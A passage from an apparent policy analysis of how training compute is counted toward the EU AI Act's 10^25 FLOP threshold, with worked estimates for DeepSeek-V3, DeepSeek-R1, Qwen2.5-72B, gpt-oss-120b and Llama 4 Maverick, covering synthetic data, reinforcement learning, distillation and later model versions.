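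| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 90.2% | 73.8% | 74.6% | 78.3% |
| AIME 2024 | harder competition mathematics | 39.2% | 23.3% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (percentile) | 51.6 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 42.0% | 24.5% | 38.8% | 50.8% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 24.9% | 17.1% | 38.2% | 28.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on every benchmark here except MMLU, where the two scored about the same. Its lead over all three rivals was largest in mathematics and programming contests. Claude was clearly better at graduate-level science and at fixing real software, and both closed models did better on questions about isolated facts. Some of DeepSeek-V3's strength in mathematics probably comes from post-training on the output of one of DeepSeek's reasoning models.

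Interconnects reported that DeepSeek-V3 had entered the top ten on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers, ahead of recent Gemini Pro models. After a week of daily use, the newsletter's writer found it very capable but thought its post-training was shallow and did not expect to keep using it. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, accepted that it outperformed GPT-4o but pointed out that GPT-4o dated from May 2024 and that matching an older model with less compute is normal in AI.

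### The $5.6 million figure

The most famous number about DeepSeek-V3 is its training cost of $5.576 million, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training on longer texts another 119,000, and post-training only 5,000. Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model, at least by the standards of 2024, for less than $6 million.

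Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, called this figure wrong as a measure of the model's cost. They compared it to presenting one part on a product's bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that its servers had a capital cost of about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, which also used them for trading.

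Estimates of the hardware vary a lot. Interconnects cites a range of 20,000 to 50,000 chips, but in equivalents of the A100, an older chip with about a third of the H100's 16-bit speed. The upper end therefore represents much less computing power than the SemiAnalysis estimate, which is also 50,000 chips. These are all outside estimates, and I would not put much weight on any one of them.

DeepSeek's report stated that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and trial runs, a passage that Interconnects later added to its article. There is also no sign that the company understated the chip-hours, which Epoch AI found, if anything, high for a model of this design. Gregory Allen, in testimony to the US Congress, accepted the figure for the final run but rejected the popular conclusion that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips.

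Most of this dispute is irrelevant to the threshold. The Act counts operations, and owning 50,000 chips adds none to a training run that used 2,048. The legally relevant part is the research excluded from the price.

### Why research runs do not count

DeepSeek tested its techniques on small models, made a few adjustments at larger scale, and then combined them in one full run. Interconnects guesses that the pre-training experiments took two to four times the compute reported for the model. If the final run took an estimated 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the experiments would have taken roughly 8 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total, including the final run, would be between 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

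That total is probably too high, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. But it would be normal for research to take a large share of compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

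The Commission does not count such experiments. Its guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and give exploratory research into more efficient training as an example. DeepSeek's engineers learned from the small models they trained along the way, but nothing from those models went into the parameters of DeepSeek-V3.

One argument for counting the experiments is that the recital on cumulative compute covers "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which could describe a lot of research. The experiments also helped make such a small final run sufficient. But counting them fairly would be hard, because one experiment may improve several later models and there is no obvious way to divide its operations among them. A company that copied DeepSeek's published methods would also have a lower count than DeepSeek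 for an identical model.

The exclusion does not apply when a developer reuses the parameters themselves. If DeepSeek had built V3 on the parameters of DeepSeek-V2, it would have had to include the compute used to train V2, about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6PD formula. DeepSeek instead started V3 from random values, so under the guidelines what it learned from V2 adds no compute to V3's total.

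## Compute spent on synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The count of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 covers only pre-training. The legal total can be larger because it also includes the compute developers use when models generate training data and practice answers for reinforcement learning. This compute adds little to DeepSeek-V3's total, but it could change the classification of a model closer to the 10^25 threshold.

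### What a provider has to count

The European Commission turns the Act's recital on cumulative compute, recital 111, into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines then give examples on both sides:

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
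| Writing synthetic data that stay private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that are publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing that do not improve the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developers something | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
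| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No |

The wider count applies only to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

For private synthetic data, the provider must count the compute used to generate every sample, including those it doesn't train on. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because it could not have picked the 10 without the others. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the provider discards all the results, none of that compute counts.

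The entry on reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, excludes only the compute used to train them. It is unclear whether the compute used to run them to score millions of answers counts, though the general rule seems to include it.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, a draft from April 2025, also counted synthetic data but had no exception for public data. It let developers use "reasonable estimates" for data they had bought or had generated with another company's model, since they might not know how many samples were discarded. The final guidelines drop that passage and rely on the general 30% margin, which is hard to meet without knowing the discard rate. A seller that kept one sample in ten would have used five times as much compute per sample sold as a seller that kept one in two. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025),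 a law firm's comparison of the two versions, lists the exclusion of public synthetic data among the changes.

The draft was clearer about P in the 6PD formula, which it defined as the number of active parameters, not the total. That definition would have ruled out the higher count for DeepSeek-V3.

Some critics wanted to exclude synthetic data from the compute count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission on the draft, argued that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute that generated the part they do use. The rule on discarded samples largely answers this objection, because developers need to know only the total compute used for generation.

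*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes a better argument for leaving out synthetic data that could be just as useful for training other models: producing such data is more like compiling an ordinary dataset than like training. The study acknowledges that the recital lists synthetic data generation, which makes its proposal hard to reconcile with the current Act. But it is right that the compute used to generate reusable data is hard to attribute to any one model. If a developer trains five models on one private synthetic dataset, the guidelines appear to add all the compute used to generate it to each model's total.

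### How much text a model would have to write

Writing a token takes only a forward pass, so it costs about two operations per active parameter instead of the six needed for training. The formula for the total becomes:

C ≈ 6 · P · D + 2 · G · T

Here G is the number of active parameters in the model that generates the data, and T is the number of tokens it generates, including those the developer discards. Like 6PD, the formula omits the compute used for attention.

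DeepSeek-V3 was about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. A model of its own size uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to write a token, so it would have to write this many to close the gap:

6.7 × 10^24 ÷ (2 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 90 trillion tokens

That is six times as much text as DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, is much closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

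| Model | Short of the threshold by | Model that writes the data | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 × 10^24 | same size (37 billion active) | 90 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 × 10^24 | dense, 405 billion | 8 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.2 × 10^24 | same size (72 billion) | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.2 × 10^24 | dense, 405 billion | 2.7 trillion |

The totals look very large, but heavy filtering would make them easier to reach. If a dense model with 405 billion parameters wrote 8.3 trillion tokens and the developer kept a tenth of them, the synthetic text would make up only about 6% of a dataset the size of DeepSeek-V3's. An outsider looking at the finished dataset would have little reason to suspect that generating this small part had taken twice as much compute as training the new model.

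DeepSeek-V3 seems to have no such hidden compute. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a later DeepSeek paper in *Nature*, the company pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but the pages were public, so the compute used to generate the answers does not count.

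The classification of Qwen2.5-72B is less clear. If a model of the same size had written all 18 trillion of Qwen2.5-72B's training tokens, with nothing discarded, generating the tokens and training on them would have taken a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Alibaba has said that it used earlier models with 72 billion parameters to write some of the data, especially for mathematics and programming, but it has not said how much. The synthetic share was probably far below 100%, so the model is probably below the threshold unless Alibaba discarded most of what it generated.

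### Why reinforcement learning needs so many answers

In pre-training, the text supplies the correct next token. Reinforcement learning has no such text, so the model has to generate its own answers.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one method in detail. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each receives a score, or reward. The software then works out how far each score is from the group's average:

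A = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Here r is the score of one answer. A positive A makes that answer more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and training on the question changes the model very little, even though generating the 16 answers still used compute.

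A single answer would not be enough to tell how well the model usually does on that question. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, called a value model, to predict the expected score. The value model is usually about as large as the main one, so DeepSeek saved a lot of computation by comparing answers within a group instead. But the guidelines exclude the training of value models, so a developer using the older method would use more computation without having to report most of the difference.

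The answers also go out of date, because they need to reflect what the model can do now and the model changes with every update. DeepSeek therefore generated new answers throughout the run, in batches of 8,192, and used each batch for 16 updates before generating the next.

The annex to the guidelines does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but there are two good reasons to count the compute used to generate answers during it. Generating the answers contributes to the model's capabilities, so it falls under the general rule. The answers are also synthetic data, and normally private. Erben and colleagues would also count this compute, although they would exclude most other synthetic data. They include the generation of training material when that material depends on the model's current state, as these answers do.

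Counting the compute used to generate answers matters most when a developer searches through many possibilities to produce each training example. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, roughly 500 times less. Although AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, a language model trained in a similar way could cross the threshold almost entirely on the compute used to generate its training data.

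### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it by further training V3's base model, which had only been pre-trained. The company first used reinforcement learning alone to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, which reasoned well but produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and alternated fine-tuning on selected examples with reinforcement learning.

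The Nature supplement gives the cost in H800 chip-hours. R1-Zero took 101,000, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000, for a total of 147,000. At the speed measured during V3's training, 385 trillion operations per second, this comes to:

147,000 × 3,600 × (385 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

R1's post-training compute is about 6% of V3's count and brings R1's total to roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit speed throughout post-training, the total would have been about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Based on the lower estimate, DeepSeek would have needed about 33 times as much post-training compute to reach the 10^25 threshold.

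The estimate of 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP is probably too high. Chips usually do less arithmetic per second when generating answers than in pre-training, because the model writes one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory at each step. The published settings also suggest that the estimate is too high. R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 211 billion tokens.

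Each of those tokens would take about ten operations per active parameter: two to generate it, six to train on it, and two to run an earlier copy of the model, which the method uses to keep the new one from changing too much. The total would be about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP excluding attention, compared with 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP estimated from R1-Zero's chip-hours. Attention adds a lot for very long answers, but most actual answers were much shorter than the length limit.

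It is debatable whether R1-Zero's hours belong in R1's count. R1 does not contain R1-Zero's parameters. If R1-Zero only supplied training examples for R1, its own training falls under the exclusion for teacher models, and only the computation used to generate the examples would count toward R1's total. That total would then be closer to 46,000 chip-hours than 147,000. DeepSeek's preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips, do not count.

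At $2 per chip-hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported this figure, which excludes the base model's $5.576 million cost at the same rate. Epoch AI had already noted that public discussion of R1 often confused pre-training with reinforcement learning. The legal compute total has to include the base model, because R1 reuses its parameters.

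Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and took less than 4% as many chip-hours as training V3. A rule that adds up operations therefore gives very little weight to the part of training that most improved the model's mathematical ability.

### A growing share of training

Few developers publish enough to separate post-training from pre-training, and their figures measure slightly different things:

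| Model | Released | Post-training as a share of pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | about 1% | outside estimate, fine-tuning only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% | chip-hours, including R1-Zero |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | comparable | developer's description |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% | developer's statement |

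The figure for Llama comes from Erben and colleagues, who had to guess the batch size. They also put R1's post-training at about 20% of its total compute, using an estimate made before DeepSeek published its chip-hours. The published hours give about 5%, which is a good reason for caution about such outside estimates. The figure for Grok 4 is the least precise, because its developer, xAI, said only that it ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale".

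The trend matters for models just below the threshold. If post-training takes the same share of compute as it did for R1, a model crosses the threshold only if its pre-training took at least 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If post-training takes as much compute as pre-training, 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training is enough. Qwen2.5-72B would cross with post-training compute equal to 29% of its pre-training compute, whereas DeepSeek-V3 would need about twice as much compute for post-training as for pre-training.

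Reinforcement learning makes it harder to predict which models will cross the threshold. The AI Office assumed in its draft that pre-training accounted for the vast majority of a model's training compute, so a provider could estimate most of the total before the main run began. But a developer can decide to extend reinforcement learning months later, after seeing how well it works.

Compute that a model uses to answer people after its release is outside the total. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the governance of such use, says the Act does not address it. The distinction is less clear if a developer collects those answers and trains its next model on them. The answers are then private synthetic data, and the guidelines, read literally, would count the compute that produced them. However, the recital covers only activities intended to improve the model, and the original purpose was to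 serve customers. The guidelines do not address this case.

### gpt-oss-120b, with known hours and unknown data

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model whose parameters anyone can download, on 5 August 2025. That was just too late for the August 2027 deadline that applies to older models. The model has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5.1 billion are active for each token. According to OpenAI's model card, training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours.

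Those hours would give 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the H100's full 16-bit speed, so the reported run could not have reached the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would have needed 67% utilisation to reach it, which is above the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give as typical. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the estimate is about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

Even 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP may be too high. With 5.1 billion active parameters, that much compute would cover training on about 98 trillion tokens, and OpenAI says only that the dataset had "trillions". The chips may have run well below 40% of their peak, as is common with models that use so few of their parameters at a time. The hours may also include some reinforcement learning, for which OpenAI gives no separate figure.

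Chip-hours for the training run would not normally include the compute used to generate training data beforehand. OpenAI describes the data as text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, but does not say how much of it came from other models. If the run took 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, it fell 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold. A model the size of gpt-oss-120b would have to generate almost 700 trillion tokens to make up the difference, which is not plausible. A dense model with 405 billion parameters would need to generate only about 8.6 trillion, including discarded text, and OpenAI had access to large models.

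gpt-oss-120b is still most likely below the threshold, because even 8.6 trillion tokens would be an unusually large amount of synthetic text. But its chip-hours cannot prove this the way DeepSeek's can for R1, because DeepSeek also disclosed where its pre-training data came from.

The mandatory public summary of training content will only partly fill this gap. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the official template covers whether the provider created synthetic data, what type it was and which models generated it, including models not on the market. It does not cover how much compute the generation took or how many samples the provider discarded. OpenAI has these numbers for its own models, and the Commission can now ask for them.

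### Lowering the count by publishing the data

The exception for public data lets a provider reduce a model's compute count without changing the model. Suppose a provider has a 72-billion-parameter model generate 20 trillion tokens, selects training data from them, and trains another model of the same size with 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used for Qwen2.5-72B. Generating the tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25. Putting the data on a public website would reduce the total to 7.8 × 10^24.

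The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because they "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This is a good reason when a developer collects text that others put online. DeepSeek could not reasonably have worked out which of its billions of web pages came from OpenAI's models, let alone how many operations each answer took. But a developer knows which data it generated and can look up the compute in its own records.

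The Commission could solve most of this problem with a narrower exception that excludes public synthetic data only if the provider neither generated them nor paid someone else to do so. But two developers could then train identical models on the same public dataset and report different totals, because only one of them had made the data. Erben and colleagues warn against this kind of distinction between data made in-house and data from elsewhere. However, the current rule has a similar flaw, since identical models can have different totals depending on whether their data are public.

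The cost of publishing also limits how often a developer would do it just to avoid classification. At 40% utilisation, generating the data in this example would take about 2 million H100 hours, or roughly $4 million at $2 an hour, and competitors could then use the data for free. Some developers might accept this to avoid the duties for systemic-risk models. Others publish datasets anyway, and the exception has the benefit of not penalising them.

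The guidelines do not specify when the data must become public, or whether a provider can publish them after training to bring a model back under the threshold. They also do not specify whether publishing the selected samples is enough if the discarded ones stay private. In the example of 100 samples, a provider that released only the best 10 could argue that its training data were public and that it did not have to count the compute used to generate any of the 100.

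If applied literally, the exception could also cover reinforcement learning. A developer could publish the millions of answers its model wrote during training and leave out the compute used to write them, although it would still have to count the compute used to update the parameters. The Commission's reason for the exception does not fit this case, because the developer generated the answers within its own training run.

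## Teacher models, later versions and modified copies

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were both trained from random initial parameters, so it is clear which training runs count toward their compute totals. Many other models build on earlier ones. A developer may train a small model to imitate a large one, release several versions of the same model, or start from parameters that another company has published. Whether the new model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can then depend on how much of the earlier model's compute is included in its total.

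### When a small model learns from a large one

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Two paragraphs of the European Commission's guidelines are relevant to distillation, but they are hard to reconcile.

Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation and similar techniques make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Paragraph 122 lists compute that providers can leave out of the count, including the compute used to train a teacher model.

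Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP training a small model on the large model's outputs. If the small model is a later development of the large one, the two are legally the same model, and both are in the systemic-risk class. If the small model is separate, its count starts at 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption probably does not apply.

The best way to reconcile the paragraphs is probably to ask whether the student had a large pre-training run of its own. A student that started from random values and learned from trillions of tokens had one, so it is a separate model. A student made by removing parts of the teacher and briefly retraining the rest did not. It also contains some of the teacher's parameters, and paragraph 121 requires a provider to count the compute used to produce any existing parameters it builds into a model. The Commission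 does not state this reading explicitly.

Law firms read the guidelines differently. According to Orrick, later development by the original provider never creates a new model. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) makes an exception for a second large pre-training run and calls the Commission's answers on new models partial. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the compute count for a distilled or quantised model must include the operations used to create the original. Quantisation stores the same parameters in a less precise format.

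DLA Piper seems right about quantised models, because they keep the original's parameters. But its reading conflicts with paragraph 122 when applied to a student model with its own parameters. The firm was discussing the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but the conflict is no smaller there, because only operations that directly update the model's own parameters count towards it. None of the three firms discusses how paragraphs 23 and 122 fit together.

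For the compute count, what matters most is whether the parameters themselves carry over:

| What the new model takes from an earlier one | Does the earlier model's training count? |
|---|---|
| Parameters, as a starting point | Yes |
| Parameters, merged or averaged with others | Yes |
| Parameters, in a less precise format | Yes, by implication |
| Text that the earlier model wrote | No, though writing it counts if the text stays private |
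| The earlier model's probabilities for each token | No, and it is unclear whether producing them counts |

Merging can therefore raise the count a lot with little computation. Averaging the parameters of two models takes almost no operations, but if each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's count is 1.2 × 10^25. If both began as copies of the same base model, the base model's training compute should presumably count only once, although the guidelines do not address this.

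### Llama 4 Maverick and its unreleased teacher

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, is the clearest case of a student model whose classification could depend on its teacher. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), distillation from Llama 4 Behemoth substantially improved its quality. Behemoth, which was still in training at the time, had 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total. Meta never released Behemoth, and Lockwood's *Llama 4* attributes this to poor performance.

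In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token actually came next. A teacher can also supply its own probabilities for every token that might have come next, which gives the student more to learn from at each step. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an outside overview of the models, describes the actual tokens as hard targets and the teacher's probabilities as soft targets. A simple way to combine the two errors is:

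L = w · L(soft) + (1 − w) · L(hard)

Here L is the total error that training is meant to reduce, and w is the weight given to the teacher. Meta changed this weight during training.

To produce soft targets, the teacher has to process the student's training data, at about two operations per active parameter for each token. Meta's model card gives about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick, so the two parts of the calculation are:

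Training Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Running Behemoth on the same tokens: 2 × (288 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Running the teacher would take almost six times as much compute as training the student, and would exceed the threshold on its own. Training Behemoth on the 30 trillion or more tokens in Meta's overall dataset would have taken at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but paragraph 122 excludes that compute.

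The guidelines leave unclear whether the compute used to run the teacher counts. The soft targets are arguably private synthetic data, since a model produced them for use in training. They also contributed to Maverick's capabilities, which favours counting this compute under the general rule. However, Behemoth wrote no new text, and its probabilities are more like labels on an existing dataset. Counting the compute would also undo much of the relief that paragraph 122 gives to distillation. The argument for counting it seems stronger, because the exclusion covers only compute used to train a teacher, not to run one.

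Maverick's case is further complicated because Meta trained it together with Behemoth, a method known as codistillation. Behemoth had to process its training data anyway, and Maverick could learn from the resulting probabilities. Meta says these shared passes covered most of Maverick's training data, and that it ran Behemoth separately only on new data.

The shared passes were part of Behemoth's training, so paragraph 122 appears to exclude them. The additional passes were not part of that training. If "majority" means more than half, the additional passes covered less than 11 trillion tokens and used less than 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

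| Behemoth's passes that count | Total for Maverick |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| Only the additional passes | less than 8.6 × 10^24 |
| All of them | 1.5 × 10^25 |

On the most natural reading, Maverick is therefore below the threshold, though it may not be far below. These totals leave out attention and post-training, and the Commission's 30% margin around an estimate of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP includes the threshold. Maverick would reach the threshold only if Meta had run Behemoth separately on at least about 13.5 trillion tokens, or 61% of Maverick's data. Meta could remove most of the doubt by publishing the actual share of the data it processed this way.

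If Meta had finished Behemoth first and then run it over all of Maverick's data, the additional passes alone would have put Maverick above the threshold. Training the models together saved computation, so Maverick's lower count reflects a real difference. But the two methods could produce equally capable students, with one above the threshold and the other below it.

### Answers taken from another company's model

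A developer can also distil a model it does not own by asking it questions and training on the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models this way, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of the same practice. DeepSeek says that the only such answers in V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages.

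Even if the accusations are true, generating the teacher's answers would probably add little to the developer's compute count. If a developer collected 10 million answers of 10,000 tokens each from a dense model with 405 billion parameters, generating those 100 billion tokens would take about 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold. The developer would have to count this compute if it kept the answers private, even though another company's chips did the work. It would also have to guess the teacher's size, because the leading American developers do not publish their closed models' parameter counts.

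The student's count excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even if that was far more than 10^25 FLOP. The count is the same whether or not the developer had permission to use the teacher's answers, though a breach of contract may matter in court.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its later versions

DeepSeek has continued to train V3 instead of replacing it with a new model for each release. In August 2025 it released V3.1, which it built from the original V3 base checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters saved after pre-training. It trained this copy on longer texts, with 630 billion tokens in sequences of about 32,000 tokens and another 209 billion in sequences of about 128,000. DeepSeek rounds the total to 840 billion in its release notice.

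*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's paper on the next version, reports another 943.7 billion tokens of training from a V3.1 checkpoint. Before that, DeepSeek used 2.1 billion tokens to train only a small new component that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. All three versions have about 37 billion active parameters.

| Stage | Tokens | 6PD | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
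| Added for V3.1 | 0.84 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | about 5 × 10^23 |
| Added for V3.2 | 0.95 trillion | 2.1 × 10^23 | at least 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Total | 16.6 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 4.5 × 10^24 |

The formula underestimates the computation for the added training because that training used much longer sequences. In V3's pre-training, on sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention added only about 28 billion operations per token. At 128,000 tokens it would add roughly 900 billion, so it would have made up most of the computation in V3.1's training at that length. V3.2 avoids much of this computation by having each token attend to only 2,048 earlier ones.

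V3.2's post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pre-training, which suggests a total of at least 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third more than V3's pre-training, but less than half the threshold. Performance increased much more than training compute. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, V3 scored 42.0% at release and V3.1 scored 66.0%. DeepSeek describes V3.2 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.

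The final guidelines seem to treat V3, V3.1 and V3.2 as one model, because none of the later training looks like a new foundational run, although the Commission sets no minimum size for such a run. The AI Office's draft set compute thresholds above which a provider's changes to its own model created a distinct model: about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the ordinary duties and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Under that draft, V3.1 and V3.2 would each have been a distinct model for the ordinary duties but probably not for the systemic-risk duties.

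If V3 and its later versions count as one model, DeepSeek can argue that the August 2027 compliance deadline for V3 also applies to the later versions. In *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, Bird & Bird welcomes the fact that older models would keep the later deadline throughout their lifecycle. Clifford Chance says only that the guidelines lend weight to the argument.

It is less clear whether updates after release should add to the count. The recital on cumulative compute covers activities that improve a model "prior to deployment". If V3.2 is legally the same model as V3, DeepSeek deployed it in December 2024, and all the later training may not count. The Commission evidently thinks this training counts, because it tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission's view makes more sense, because otherwise a provider could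 release a small early version and then train it indefinitely without ever crossing the threshold.

### Specialist teachers inside one model

Some developers now use distillation as a step in making a single model, which makes the exclusion for teachers much more important. For V3.2, DeepSeek made several copies of the base model and used large-scale reinforcement learning to train each one in a single area, such as mathematics, programming or web search. These specialists then produced training data for the final model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, models trained on these data performed almost as well as the specialists, and further reinforcement learning eliminated the remaining difference.

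*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar process with a different last step, called on-policy distillation. The final model, as the student, writes its own answers, and the specialists supply their probabilities for each token. Training then reduces a measure of the difference, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(student) · log [p(student) ÷ p(teacher)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. D is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, and large when the student assigns high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

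It is unclear whether the reinforcement learning that trained the specialists counts. It contributed to the final model's capabilities, and under paragraph 23 it looks like ordinary development of that model. But the specialists are also teachers, and paragraph 122 excludes a teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the literal wording favours leaving it out.

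Taken to its limit, that wording would also exclude pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distillation from DeepSeek-R1 into V3, and DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model. If the two count as one model, the compute used to train the teacher, R1, includes V3's pre-training. The Commission can't have meant to exclude pre-training, since it requires providers to count everything that directly updates a model's parameters. The phrase may only be there to prevent double counting.

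The ambiguity could change how a model near the threshold is classified. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and spends 10^23 on each of eight specialists. The total before the final stage is 1.03 × 10^25 if the specialists' training counts, and 9.5 × 10^24 if it does not. If the developer had averaged the specialists' parameters instead of distilling them, all of their training would clearly count. A better rule would exclude the training compute only of teachers that the developer trained for some other purpose.

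### When another company changes the model

When another company modifies a model, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the calculation is:

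Original training: 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP

One third: 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

A company would have to train all of Qwen2.5-72B's parameters on about 6 trillion more tokens to reach the one-third mark. At 40% utilisation, this would take about 1.8 million H100 hours and cost about $3.6 million at $2 an hour. Few companies train someone else's model this much, and the Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present.

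The company would then be the provider of a model just above 10^25 FLOP, if it inherits Alibaba's count. Paragraph 121 suggests that it does, because the paragraph covers any existing parameters, not only the developer's own. A recital limits a modifier's obligations to its modification, but the Commission applies this limit to the ordinary documentation, copyright policy and training summary. If the count were also limited to the modification, a model built on Qwen2.5-72B would have a total of only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would make little sense as a measure of its capabilities.

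Under the one-third rule, a company can modify a model enough to push it over the 10^25 threshold without becoming its provider. Qwen2.5-72B is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so a company that added 2.4 × 10^24 would cross it but fall short of the one-third mark. Alibaba's own model would still be below the threshold, so neither company would clearly owe the systemic-risk duties. The gap is much wider for an original model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, where an extra 5 × 10^23 crosses the threshold but a modifier reaches the one-third mark only at 3.2 × 10^24.

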